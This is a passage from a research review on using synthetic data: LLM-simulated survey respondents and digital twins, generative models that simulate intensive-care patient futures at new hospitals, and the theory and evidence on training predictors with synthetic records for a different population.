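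| Republican vote, simulated | 39.1% | 43.2% | 47.2% |
| Correlation, everyone | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Correlation, strong partisans | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Correlation, independents | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Same vote, independents | 59% | 62% | 53% |

When GPT-3 listed words to describe each party's supporters, human judges thought 61.2% of its lists came from people, compared with 61.7% of the lists people wrote. The associations between its survey answers were also close in strength to those between real respondents' answers.

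However, the profiles stated each person's party and ideology, which probably accounts for much of the high overall correlation, since someone who guessed that strong Republicans vote Republican would also do very well. Independents are a harder test, and in 2020 the simulated votes matched theirs about as often as a coin toss would. Argyle and colleagues reply that independents are difficult for anyone to predict because they are less interested in politics and more torn between the parties.

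The 2020 election, which took place after GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, has both the highest correlation and the largest error in the Republican share (six points). As with patients' risks, ranking respondents well did not guarantee an accurate overall share.

Tigre and Souto summarize a more demanding test by Bisbee and colleagues (2024), who used GPT-3.5 to simulate ANES respondents. Bisbee and colleagues used both the simulated and the real respondents to estimate how characteristics such as age and party relate to people's feelings about social and political groups. The two datasets gave significantly different values for 48% of the regression coefficients, and 32% of those had the opposite sign, so a researcher using the simulated data would have got the direction of about 15% of all the relationships wrong. The simulated answers also varied much less than the real ones among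 people with the same profile.

Both models are now long out of date. Since then, the method's better results have mostly been for averages. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) describes a study in which GPT-4's predictions for 70 preregistered experiments correlated at 0.91 with the actual treatment effects. The method's inventors have also become more cautious. In *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues urge social scientists to stay focused on valid inference about real people, and their main example is validating model output.

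### Familiar questions and new ones

Some of the most detailed tests of newer models come from Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people and so has a commercial interest in the outcome. In *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research* (2025), Morris, Leff and Enns gave GPT-5 each respondent's voting record and opinion on tariffs as well as a demographic profile. The extra information did not reliably improve its predictions. The setup that best predicted voting intentions for Congress was the worst at predicting approval of President Trump, and its estimate for a question on immigration was 11.3 points off.

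Morris and Leff (2026) invited other researchers to submit survey questions for *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* They put these questions to 2,000 Americans and to GPT-5.2, which they prompted with those people's profiles. Across 52 questions that allowed a single answer, the simulated share choosing each option differed from the human share by an average of 14.5 percentage points. The average error was 12.1 points for politics and 23.4 for health care.

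The model was most accurate on questions that divide people by party, such as whether restricting Black Lives Matter protests is acceptable, where its error was 2.5 points. It did badly on questions about personal experience and everyday judgement, with an error of 33 points on whether employers respect online degrees as much as traditional ones. When people could choose several answers, the model never picked an option that 40% of them had chosen.

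Morris, Leff and Enns then built the strongest system they could. They drew 1,000 adults from census records, used 15,000 real interviews to predict each adult's party and past vote, and asked GPT-5.4 for the probability of each answer to 16 political questions. The average error fell to 6.6 points. The error was 1.8 points for voting intentions and 2.1 for Trump's approval rating, close to what would be expected from repeating a real poll of that size. It was 12.8 points for awareness of events in Venezuela that happened after the model was trained. Increasing the panel from 500 simulated people to 5,000 reduced the average error by just 0.1 points.

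Simulated respondents are therefore most accurate on questions that pollsters have already asked many times, where a new estimate is worth least.

### Subgroups and the spread of answers

Newer models still simulate subgroups less accurately than the whole population. In the GPT-5.4 test, Morris and colleagues found average errors of 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents, compared with 6.6 for the whole population. The simulated partisans' answers were too evenly split. GPT-3.5 had erred in the other direction, with its simulated Democrats rating their own party 90 out of 100, while real Democrats rated it 73. The studies used different prompts and questions, so the change may not be due to the model alone. Still, a correction developed for one system could increase the errors of another.

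In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) tested 18 models against a large American election survey. They also found weak subgroup results, along with severe sensitivity to prompt wording.

A simulated panel can be right about every question and still contain unrealistic people. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026), Kumagae and Kaneko treat each person's answers to 100 questions as a point and measure the distance from each real respondent to the nearest simulated one. They divide the 95th percentile of these distances by the same percentile for distances between real people. A ratio of 1 means the simulated sample covers the population as well as another sample of real people would. A higher ratio means it leaves out some kinds of people.

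| | World Values Survey (US) | ANES 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Another real sample | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Statistical model with correlated answers | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Each answer drawn independently | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| The same six, with each question's totals corrected | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |

The language models covered the population less well than even the artificial people in the third row, whose answers are independent of one another. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the language models, because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted both statistical methods to the same people the methods were meant to cover. But correcting each question's totals gave the language models similar help, and they still covered the population much less well than the model with correlated answers.

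Three of the six models produced simulated people who clustered around typical respondents. On ANES, the other three tended to produce combinations of answers unlike those of any real person. In a smaller test, the more capable GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro covered ANES respondents very slightly better than independent draws did, but the people they simulated also clustered more.

If simulated answers vary less than real ones, a researcher who uses them to plan a survey will interview too few people. The number of interviews needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance of the answers, so if the simulated answers have half the real standard deviation, the researcher will interview a quarter of the people required.

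In *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, Barrie and Cerina (2026) compared simulated respondents from 28 language models with real respondents to the 2024 US General Social Survey. They found that the simulated people's attitudes do not relate to one another as real people's do.

### Surveys outside the United States

The most recent test of successive models uses a workplace psychology survey of 263 Lithuanian employees. In *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave 47 language models the profiles of 100 of these employees and scored the results from 0 to 1. The score combines the distribution of answers, the correlations between them and several other properties.

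The best model scored 0.81, about the same as a statistical model fitted to other employees (0.82). Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.74, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored lowest, at 0.51. The newest release did significantly worse than an earlier one in five of ten product lines and significantly better in none. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė ran the models with minimal reasoning, so other settings might give different results. The score also cannot show whether the best models match real people. With only the original 100 employees as the reference, eight models scored higher than the average for a second group of 100 real employees.

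The simulated answers again varied too little between respondents. Differences between respondents answering the same question made up about 81% of the variation in the real answers, but only 53% of the variation in the typical language model's answers.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also tested fourteen "decision models", a new type of model that returns a probability for each point on a rating scale. When averaged over the panel, these probabilities were much closer to the real frequencies than rounded answers were. Drawing each answer at random from the probabilities restored much of the spread but weakened the match with the real correlations between answers, by more than half in seven models.

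They also trained a regression on 163 real employees to predict individual answers from the same profiles, but it was only 1.0% better than predicting the overall answer frequencies for everyone. This suggests a limit for any method based on profiles. Age, education, job and the other recorded characteristics are weak predictors of a particular employee's answers to these questions, so even a perfect model could not recover individual answers from them.

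Accuracy also varies within countries. Using a Chilean survey, González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas (2025) found accuracy above 90% for questions about trust, but accuracy varied widely between questions, and agreement was highest among people aged 45 to 59. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) cites an earlier study in Singapore, where simulated answers were most accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian profiles and much less accurate for Malays aged 35 to 44. A simulated panel that is accurate for a country's majority may therefore be inaccurate for the minority a researcher wants to study.

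### Digital twins

If a demographic profile contains too little information, a researcher can add a person's own earlier answers. A respondent simulated from one person's answers is called a digital twin. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui et al., 2025) provides a dataset for building twins of 2,058 Americans, each of whom answered 500 questions over about two and a half hours. The researchers held back 88 questions from well-known psychology experiments and a shopping task, and asked people to answer these again at least two weeks later.

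People's second answers matched their first with 81.7% accuracy. The twins reached about 72%, or 88% of the human figure. High scores are easier to reach on this measure because it gives partial credit for near misses. If real answers were spread evenly from 0 to 100, a twin that always answered 50 would score 75%.

*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports a stricter test, in which the same people took part in entirely new studies and researchers compared their answers with their twins'. The correlation was only about 0.20, according to Tigre and Souto's summary, and the twins' faults included stereotyping, too little individuality and more rational answers than people give. The better results on the original dataset may be partly due to the models' prior exposure to the experiments. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) notes that its experiments are classics,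 which may have appeared in the models' training data.

*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes twins of 1,052 Americans, each based on the transcript of a two-hour interview. The twins predicted people's answers to the General Social Survey 85% as accurately as those people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Morris and colleagues object that these twins were not significantly better than simpler ones at predicting personality or behaviour in economic games. Interviewing each person for two hours also removes much of the cost advantage.

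### Fine-tuning on survey answers

Fine-tuning, or further training on real survey answers, is meant to correct P(V|B) itself. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-14B on examples that each contained a respondent's profile, a question and the real answer, and kept later survey waves for testing. The respondents used for fine-tuning are a documented part of the model's source population, so an analyst can at least compare them with the target population.

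*AlignSurvey* (2025) reports consistent and significant gains from fine-tuning on a range of survey tasks. The benefit depends on how similar the new use is to the training surveys. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė cite a model by Kim and Lee, trained on the General Social Survey, that was good at filling in missing answers but worse on questions nobody had asked before.

*Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) distinguishes between training a model on a few collected answers to a new question and applying the model to new questions and populations without collecting any answers. The second approach is cheaper but assumes that the patterns in the old surveys still hold. Morris and colleagues point out that training data on opinions about a recent event would have to come from a new survey, which is the expense that simulation was supposed to avoid.

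### Deciding whether to trust a panel

Tigre and Souto propose that companies wanting to use a simulated panel should check whether the profiles cover their customers, whether different language models agree, and whether simulated answers track real ones within each subgroup. The first two checks need no human answers, but can only rule a panel out.

Their ANES results show why agreement between models is not enough. This table gives average ratings of the Democratic Party out of 100, using models from 2023 or earlier.

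| | Real | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Falcon-40B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 73.4 | 90.3 | 84.2 | 55.1 |
| Independents | 42.2 | 58.7 | 56.6 | 39.3 |
| Republicans | 21.7 | 19.0 | 33.0 | 24.7 |

All three models rank the groups correctly, which is not difficult with only three groups, but their simulated ratings for Democratic respondents are up to 35 points apart. GPT-4 gets the gap between Democratic and Republican respondents almost exactly right but rates the party at least 10 points too high in every group.

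To compare individual answers, Tigre and Souto calculate a calibration slope within each subgroup:

slope = Cov(real, simulated) / Var(simulated)

The slope measures how much real answers rise, on average, when simulated answers rise by one point. The ideal is 1, and the researchers accept anything from 0.5 to 1.5. For Falcon-40B on ANES, the slopes ran from −0.004 to 0.274. Differences between its simulated respondents barely predicted differences between real ones, and the researchers concluded that the simulated panel should be abandoned.

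The Twin-2K-500 panel, which used GPT-4.1-mini to simulate real people, matched them closely on purchases of 40 grocery products. The simulated twins bought 43.1% of the time and the real people 44.1%, with slopes between 0.80 and 0.93 across age, race and income groups. The twins matched people much less closely on tasks where people tend to reason badly. The rank correlation between twins and people was 0.86 for purchases but only 0.39 for the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed description more likely than a general one that includes it.

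The panel also failed for purchases when the target population changed. When Tigre and Souto used it to represent people with incomes of at least $75,000, the slopes fell to between 0.21 and 0.28, and for people aged 18 to 29 they were between 0.16 and 0.54. The low slopes for young people are surprising because every age group in the full sample had a slope of about 0.86 or more. The twins of young people evidently track young people's purchases, so the low slopes probably come from using the whole panel to represent one part of the population.

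Like a correlation, a slope near 1 does not show whether the answers are consistently too high or too low, so an analyst must also compare the averages. Tigre and Souto describe their cut-offs as working defaults, and they are inconsistent about slopes below 0.5. In one place they say to abandon the panel for that group, and in another they allow correction, which requires further data on who was invited to the survey and who replied.

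Deciding that simulated answers can be trusted always requires real answers to the same question from people in the target population, including every subgroup that matters to the decision. In Tigre and Souto's invented example, a company surveys 200 of its customers and finds a slope of 1.12 for young urban women and 0.48 for rural women over 55. It can use the simulated panel for the first group but must rely on the survey for the second. Tigre and Souto give no minimum number of respondents, because the number depends on the question, the subgroup and how much people's answers vary. A conclusion that the panel can be trusted holds only for the kind of question, model version, prompt, population and period tested, so a company that switches to a newer model needs to check it against real answers again.

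## Predictions made by simulating futures in new hospitals

Hospitals can also use simulation to predict what will happen to a particular patient. A generative event model continues the patient's record many times, and an analyst counts how often each event occurs in these simulated futures. One set of futures can be used to estimate the risks of death, ventilation and kidney injury, so nobody has to train a separate model for each. At a new hospital, however, the futures still follow the patterns of the hospitals where the model was trained.

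### From a record to a risk

TWICE, the intensive-care model that Lyu and colleagues built, represents a record as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model represents text. A laboratory result takes two tokens, one for the test and one for the tenth of the training values that the result falls into. Other tokens mark the passage of time. The prediction, made 24 hours after a patient enters intensive care, has four steps:

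1. Give the model the last 2,048 tokens of the patient's record.
2. Draw the next token at random from the model's probabilities, add it to the record, and continue until the simulated patient dies or leaves hospital, 30 simulated days pass, or the future reaches 8,192 tokens.
3. Do this 50 times.
4. Set aside the futures that stopped before settling the question, and calculate the share of the rest in which the event occurs.

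If 40 simulated futures show whether the patient dies in hospital, and the patient dies in 10 of them, the predicted risk is 25%. The estimate is fairly coarse. For an event with a 10% risk under the model, 50 futures give a standard error of about 4 percentage points. *Foundation Model of Electronic Medical Records for Adaptive Risk Estimation* (Renc, Grzeszczyk and colleagues, 2025) used the same method with at least 100 futures, which reduces the standard error to about 3 points or less.

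Setting aside unfinished futures can introduce bias, because the futures that finish tend to be those in which the patient dies or leaves soon. When the token limit was lowered from 8,192 to 4,096, the share of TWICE's futures that showed whether the patient died in hospital fell from 70% to 58%. TWICE's average predicted risk of death did not change, but a version trained on shorter stretches of record overstated the risk at the lower limit. If none of a patient's futures shows whether an event happens, TWICE uses the event's frequency in its training data, the source population's base rate, as the patient's predicted risk.

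### How a new hospital changes the futures

The model can use only codes that were in its training data, so someone has to translate the new hospital's codes or leave them out. The mix of codes can still differ after translation. Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *FlatASCEND*, moved a model unchanged from one American intensive-care database to another that had 12 times as many diagnosis tokens, and the quality of its simulated records fell sharply. Its perplexity in the new database was 776, roughly equivalent to choosing each next token from 776 equally likely ones.

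Testing and charting habits can also affect predictions. A hospital that records vital signs more often produces longer records, so simulated futures may reach the token limit sooner, and more of them may end before the outcome is known. For an outcome such as high lactate, TWICE counts only futures that include a lactate test, and the model learned from the source hospitals which patients get one.

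Differences in care between hospitals can make the model's predictions less accurate because treatments are also signs of illness. When Lyu and colleagues inserted an order for norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, TWICE's predicted chance of adequate blood pressure within the hour fell by 1.4 percentage points. In its training data, patients received the drug when their blood pressure was failing. At a hospital that starts the drug earlier, the model could therefore overestimate how sick the treated patients are.

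Errors in base rates accumulate over a simulated future. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening each hour at the new hospital, but the model uses the source hospital's 1.5%. Over 24 hours, the predicted risk is 30% instead of 21%. The model also adds each simulated event to the record it continues from, so a spurious fall in blood pressure can lead it to simulate drugs and ventilation too. After 2,048 simulated tokens, none of the patient's real entries remain in TWICE's context window, so the model predicts only from its own output.

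### TWICE in two other databases

Lyu and colleagues trained the TWICE model on 127,332 intensive-care patients at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. They compared it with the best of 144 supervised configurations, meaning models trained directly on known outcomes. This was LightGBM, a widely used method that combines many decision trees, with a separate model for each outcome and summaries of the previous 24 hours as input. On 19 prediction tasks at Mass General Brigham, TWICE and LightGBM performed about equally, with average AUROCs of 0.836 and 0.834.

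They then applied both models, without retraining or recalibration, to two public databases. MIMIC-IV comes from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and the eICU sample comes from 125 hospitals across the United States. Two tasks had no positive cases there, which left 17.

Calibration error in the table is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, an analyst sorts the predicted risks into ten bands of equal width, finds the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each band, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more patients.

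| | Mass General Brigham | MIMIC-IV | eICU |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, TWICE | 0.830 | 0.737 | 0.763 |
| AUROC, LightGBM | 0.829 | 0.741 | 0.734 |
| Calibration error, TWICE | 0.032 | 0.051 | 0.090 |
| Calibration error, LightGBM | 0.013 | 0.057 | 0.080 |
| Died in hospital | 12.1% | 14.6% | 8.6% |
| Stays with invasive ventilation | 42.3% | 50.9% | 27.4% |
| Recorded values in LightGBM's 24-hour summary | 154 | 84 | 55 |

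TWICE's AUROC fell more at another Boston hospital, the source of MIMIC-IV, than across the American hospitals in eICU, so geographical distance predicted the loss poorly. In MIMIC-IV, the difference between the two models' AUROCs was too small to distinguish from chance. In eICU, TWICE's AUROC was higher by 0.029 (95% confidence interval 0.011 to 0.048). Because both models lost accuracy, Lyu and colleagues attribute most of the fall to differences between the databases.

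Some of those differences arose when the researchers translated the records. They matched 87% of laboratory results in MIMIC-IV and 98% in eICU to codes used at Mass General Brigham, but did not translate procedures, imaging orders, types of clinical note or diagnoses. The eICU stays date from 2014 and 2015, before the training data began, so the researchers entered 2017 as the admission year. The sparser eICU records may also help explain TWICE's lead there, if missing values affect LightGBM's fixed summaries more, but the study didn't test this.

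The losses varied greatly between tasks. This table gives TWICE's AUROC for five of them.

| | Mass General Brigham | MIMIC-IV | eICU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure within 6 hours | 0.872 | 0.833 | 0.851 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.900 | 0.848 | 0.879 |
| Start of ventilation within 24 hours | 0.861 | 0.730 | 0.667 |
| End of ventilation within 24 hours | 0.819 | 0.677 | 0.655 |
| Discharge from intensive care within 24 hours | 0.826 | 0.718 | 0.694 |

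Low blood pressure and death remained fairly predictable, while events that depend on a clinician's decision became much harder to predict. LightGBM showed the same pattern on these tasks. This would be expected if care differed more between the hospitals than physiology did. However, the researchers inferred ventilation from recorded ventilator settings, so differences in charting could account for some of the drop in performance.

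The model that ranked patients better did not always estimate their risks more accurately. In eICU, TWICE ranked patients by their risk of dying in hospital better than LightGBM did, with an AUROC of 0.843 compared with 0.805. But its calibration error was 0.052, compared with LightGBM's 0.006. An average gap of about five percentage points between predicted and observed risk is large when 8.6% of patients die. In MIMIC-IV, TWICE had the lower calibration error for deaths in hospital, 0.023 compared with 0.041.

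### Severe acidaemia in eICU

Calibration was worst for severe acidaemia, in which the blood becomes dangerously acidic. Lyu and colleagues defined it as a pH below 7.20 within 24 hours. They included only patients who had a pH test in that time and no pH below 7.20 the day before. In eICU, 3.9% of these patients met the definition, and TWICE's calibration error was 0.267.

Nearly all of that error must come from predicted risks that were too high. Only 3.9% of patients had the event, so underestimates can account for at most 3.9 of the 26.7 points. TWICE's predictions therefore averaged at least 23%, about six times the true rate. The event rate at Mass General Brigham was 21.2%. LightGBM's calibration error was even higher, at 0.332, so the failure isn't specific to simulated futures.

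The eICU patients' lower death rate is consistent with their being less sick, but this seems unlikely to be the full explanation. A change in base rate alone should leave the ranking almost intact, and TWICE's AUROC for severe acidaemia fell from 0.780 to 0.639. The AUROC fell even further in MIMIC-IV, to 0.566, although 22.5% of patients there had severe acidaemia, nearly the same share as at Mass General Brigham.

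Differences in laboratory codes are another possible cause. The codes that define acidaemia differ between the databases, so Lyu and colleagues planned in advance to repeat their analysis without the two acidaemia tasks. In MIMIC-IV, they assigned each blood-gas result an arterial or venous code according to the recorded specimen, while results in eICU are labelled as arterial. Venous blood is normally slightly more acidic than arterial blood, so the same patient's pH could be above 7.20 in an arterial sample and below it in a venous one.

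The event rates themselves give a further hint:

| Eligible patients whose pH fell below | Mass General Brigham | MIMIC-IV | eICU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.30 | 27.8% | 30.5% | 11.6% |
| 7.20 | 21.2% | 22.5% | 3.9% |

In eICU the severe form is a third as common as the milder one, which is medically plausible. In the other two databases it is about three-quarters as common. That is surprisingly high and may mean that their codes cover a different set of samples, but the evidence is weak because the two tasks exclude different patients. Sicker patients and a different kind of sample can both lower the recorded pH, so an analyst can't separate measurement shift from a real difference between patients without knowing what each hospital's codes cover.

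Problems with these codes do not explain most of the overall loss. On the other 15 tasks, TWICE's average AUROC still fell from 0.836 to 0.758 in MIMIC-IV and 0.782 in eICU. Its calibration error in eICU was 0.069 on those tasks, compared with 0.047 for LightGBM.

### The federated study

Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026) report a much more favourable result for generative models in *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*. They used 122,251 intensive-care hospitalizations from the University of Chicago, Northwestern Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess. Experts had already translated all three sets of records into a common format, which removed much of the problem of unfamiliar codes. The patients still differed considerably. For example, 55% of the University of Chicago's patients were African American, compared with 7% of Beth Israel's.

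Burkhart and colleagues trained a generative event model at each health system. They used the model's internal representation of each patient's first 24 hours, a list of 1,024 numbers, as the input to a logistic regression for each of 12 later outcomes, rather than simulating futures. This table gives average AUROCs, with losses calculated before rounding.

| | Same health system | Different health system | Loss |
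|---|---|---|---|
| Generative model's representation | 0.810 | 0.785 | 0.025 |
| LightGBM | 0.793 | 0.715 | 0.079 |
| Logistic regression on recorded events | 0.764 | 0.687 | 0.077 |

In one comparison, LightGBM predicted the use of drugs that raise blood pressure at Beth Israel with an AUROC of 0.840 when trained there and 0.668 when trained in Chicago. The generative model's AUROC fell less, from 0.845 when trained at Beth Israel to 0.795 when trained in Chicago.

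Whether this comparison is fair depends on which patients the researchers used to fit the logistic regressions that turned the representations into predictions. The methods section describes fitting them on each dataset's training patients and applying them to its held-out patients. This appears to include the transferred models, although the paper does not state this explicitly. If so, the generative model benefited from known outcomes in the new health system that LightGBM did not have.

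In the same study, training one generative model on all three health systems' records raised the average AUROC only from 0.810 to 0.816. In federated training, each system trains on its own records and shares only the model's parameters. The better versions of this came within about 0.02 of pooled training. Models from other health systems were most useful to a hospital with few records. Once a hospital had several thousand patients of its own, a generative model trained on their records was generally competitive.

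### Does generative pretraining transfer better?

The two studies seem to disagree about how well generative models transfer. The generative models lost 0.025 in the federated study, but 0.093 and 0.067 in the TWICE tests. The supervised models' losses were much more consistent, at 0.079 in the federated study and 0.088 and 0.096 in the TWICE tests. Access to local outcomes could explain much of the difference in the generative models' losses, as could the federated study's better-matched data and its use of representations instead of simulated futures.

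Training on outcomes from a new hospital can greatly improve a model's predictions there. *PULSE-ICU* (2025) describes a pretrained intensive-care model that doesn't simulate futures. Applied unchanged to outside datasets, the model had an average AUROC of about 0.65, and further training on known outcomes from those datasets raised this by 0.20 to 0.25.

A hospital with enough known outcomes to fit new classifiers could also use them to train its own supervised model. In the federated study, LightGBM trained at the same health system scored 0.793, slightly higher than the transferred generative model's 0.785. Any advantage of the imported representation would therefore have to be at hospitals with too few known outcomes to train such a model, but the study didn't vary the number of outcomes available to the logistic regressions.

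TWICE provides the fairer comparison for a hospital with no outcome data, because neither model received any outcome data from the new databases. The generatively pretrained model was better at ranking in one database and tied in the other, with no consistent advantage in calibration. These results support a modest and variable benefit from generative pretraining, and are much weaker evidence than the threefold difference in the federated study appears to provide.

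### Other tests of transfer

Few other studies have tested simulated futures at a new hospital. Renc and colleagues evaluated their model, ETHOS, on held-out patients from MIMIC-IV, the same database that supplied its training data. They found it well calibrated there, but this doesn't show that its predicted risks would be accurate elsewhere. Delphi-2M performed almost as well in its Danish test, but the reported result measures only how well it ranked people by risk.

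Pang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *CEHR-XGPT*, trained a model on about 2.6 million patients at Columbia University's hospital and tested its simulated futures only on other Columbia patients. They also tested the model at Stanford, but with two other approaches. In the first, they dropped codes that were not in the model's vocabulary and fitted new classifiers to its representations. In the second, they added more than 5,000 Stanford codes and retrained the whole model. It predicted new diagnoses better than all the models they compared it with, including one trained on Stanford records. This is good evidence that its representations were useful at Stanford after adaptation, but it doesn't test the method of counting simulated futures.

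Lutsker and colleagues also used local outcomes when they tested HealthFormer's disease predictions in UK Biobank. They fitted survival models for 30 diseases and causes of death, using HealthFormer's representations of the participants.

The Curiosity models, or CoMET, learn from hundreds of health systems, so a new hospital's patients are more likely to resemble some of those in the training data. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Mankowski, Ramsis and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version, which has 4.3 billion parameters, compared with 1 billion for the largest earlier model, and extends the simulation method to children. The paper lists calibration at individual sites and performance in new settings among the things that still need validation.

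## Training other models on synthetic data for a different population

A hospital that cannot obtain another hospital's records may still receive synthetic versions of them and use these to train a prediction model for its own patients. The process has four steps, and each can add error. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a disease affects 20% of old people in the source population and 30% in an older, sicker target population:

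1. A developer fits a generator to the source data. Old people are scarce there, and smoothing lowers their disease rate to 18%.
2. The developer samples 1,000 synthetic records. About 200 describe old people, so chance alone gives their disease rate a standard error of 2.7 percentage points.
3. The hospital trains a predictor on these records. The predictor may be too simple for the real pattern, or may rely on quirks of the generator that no real patient shares.
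4. The hospital applies the predictor to its own patients. If the predictor has learned the generator's 18% exactly, it underestimates old people's risk by 12 points.

Two of those 12 points come from the generator and ten from the difference between the populations. Generating a million records would remove only the chance error in the second step. Delphi-2M lost little AUROC when retrained on synthetic records, but the test participants came from the source population, so that loss doesn't include the effect of a population difference.

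### Where new information can come from

A generator fitted only to source data contains no information about the target population beyond what was in that data. If older patients at the target hospital have a higher disease rate for reasons the source records don't cover, drawing more synthetic samples can't reveal it. The generator adds only its built-in assumptions, such as that similar patients have similar risks.

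Kulynych and colleagues distinguish two ways of enlarging a training set. "Bootstrapped" augmentation adds synthetic records from a generator fitted to that same set. In external augmentation, the generator also draws on other sources, such as another hospital's data or a pretrained model. Only external augmentation can supply information about the target population that the training set lacks.

Bootstrapped augmentation can still help a little, because the generator's assumptions may keep a predictor from overfitting a small sample. Kulynych and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which it was at best modestly better than two much simpler methods: copying existing records at random, and SMOTE, which interpolates between similar records.

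Huet-Dastarac, Dankar and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *An Evaluation of Pretrained Generative Models for Augmenting Small Health Data*. They drew 50 or 350 records from each of 13 health datasets, added between 5 and 10,000 synthetic records, and tested the resulting predictors on 10,000 real records from the same dataset. The predictors were LightGBM and TabPFN, a model its developers had already trained on many artificial prediction tasks.

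| Average change in AUROC from adding synthetic records | 50 real records | 350 real records |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, with records from language models | +0.076 | +0.008 |
| TabPFN, with the best generator for each dataset | +0.009 (not significant) | +0.001 (not significant) |

TabPFN's calibration did improve significantly with 50 records. But adding random copies of the real records worked about as well as adding synthetic ones for both AUROC and calibration. Huet-Dastarac and colleagues conclude that the gains came mainly from a larger sample, and recommend copying as the default.

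The evidence for this conclusion is narrow. The study tested copying only with TabPFN, which had little to gain from any method. Copies also add no new patients, so "sample size" here can only mean the size of the training file. LightGBM gained much more. With 50 real records, synthetic records from pretrained language models improved its performance by 0.021 more than those from generators fitted from scratch, which may reflect the language models' outside knowledge. Because every test set came from the same dataset as the training records, the study provides no evidence on whether any of these methods helps in another population.

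*Conditional generation of medical time series for extrapolation to underrepresented populations* describes HealthGen, a generator trained on intensive-care records that can produce cohorts with a different demographic mix from the source. In some settings, training on these cohorts made predictions fairer. However, the generator still learns the outcomes within each group from the source data.

### When the synthetic data cover the target

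Odunlami and colleagues work out when a binary classifier trained on synthetic data must succeed on real data. The classifier learns from a synthetic distribution Q and is then applied to a target distribution P_T. They assume that labels follow the same rule in both distributions, so there is no concept shift and the generator labels its own output correctly.

Suppose also that the ratio P_T(x)/Q(x) never exceeds some number C. No kind of case is then more than C times as common in the target as in the synthetic data, so an average penalty over the target is at most C times the average over the synthetic data. From this it follows that

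excess error in the target ≤ √(2 × C × D)

Excess error is the error rate beyond that of the best possible classifier. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted label probabilities, averaged over synthetic cases. D has a fixed part, which depends on how well this type of model can represent the true rule, and a part that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of synthetic records. Apart from the factor √C, this is the same guarantee as for a model trained on the target population.

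In the invented example, a perfect copy of the source is 20% old, and the target is 50% old with the same disease rates. C is therefore 2.5, and the limit on the error is about 1.6 times as high as it would be with target data. Offsetting that increase takes 6.25 times as many records, because the part of D that shrinks does so only in proportion to 1/√n. For a group that makes up 10% of the target and 0.1% of the synthetic data, C is 100, and offsetting it takes 10,000 times as many records. These are worst-case figures, and an actual predictor may need far fewer records.

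A weaker guarantee holds when the ratio has no upper limit but the average of its square over the synthetic data is finite. If we ignore the fixed part of D, halving the error bound takes 256 times as many records in this case, compared with 16 times as many when the ratio has an upper limit.

Odunlami and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the synthetic data filled a disc and the real data lay on a ring inside it. Networks trained on the synthetic data learned nearly as fast as networks trained on real data, but with small samples their results varied much more from run to run. The researchers recommend generating many more synthetic records than the number of real records one would need.

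The assumption about labels is hard to meet for health records, because the generator usually produces the outcome along with the other variables. The diffusion model that made high blood sugar look protective would violate this assumption no matter how well its records covered the target population.

### When coverage fails

If the target population includes cases that the generator never produces, good results on synthetic data do not guarantee good results on those cases. A flexible enough classifier could follow the correct rule wherever synthetic data exist and the opposite rule everywhere else, which would give it the highest possible error on the missing cases. Even unlimited synthetic data could not distinguish it from a classifier that is right everywhere.

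Making the synthetic data more similar to the real data doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Suppose a generator reproduces real photographs perfectly except for a faint pattern in the pixels. The two sets are almost identical by most measures of distance, but they have no image in common. A classifier could apply one rule to images with the pattern and another to images without it.

Odunlami and colleagues built such a classifier for modern image generators. They took 10,400 photographs of big cats and bears from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and had a model caption each one. Four generators then produced 32,200 images from the captions. They trained a network on the synthetic images with correct labels and on the real photographs with inverted labels. Its error rate was at most 0.5% on synthetic images and 99.25% on real ones.

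The result shows that this failure is possible and that a test on synthetic images would miss it. It does not show that training on synthetic images alone would cause the failure, because here the inverted labels caused it. The result is also evidence that real and synthetic images barely overlap. If they did overlap, the correct and inverted labels would conflict, and no network could fit both. In a separate test, another network could tell real images from synthetic ones with almost perfect accuracy, even though many of the synthetic images look photorealistic.

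Odunlami and colleagues trained 90 ordinary networks of varied design on synthetic images alone. For each generator, the networks that made fewer errors on synthetic images also tended to make fewer on real ones. For Qwen-Image, differences in error on synthetic images accounted for 92% of the variation in error on real ones.

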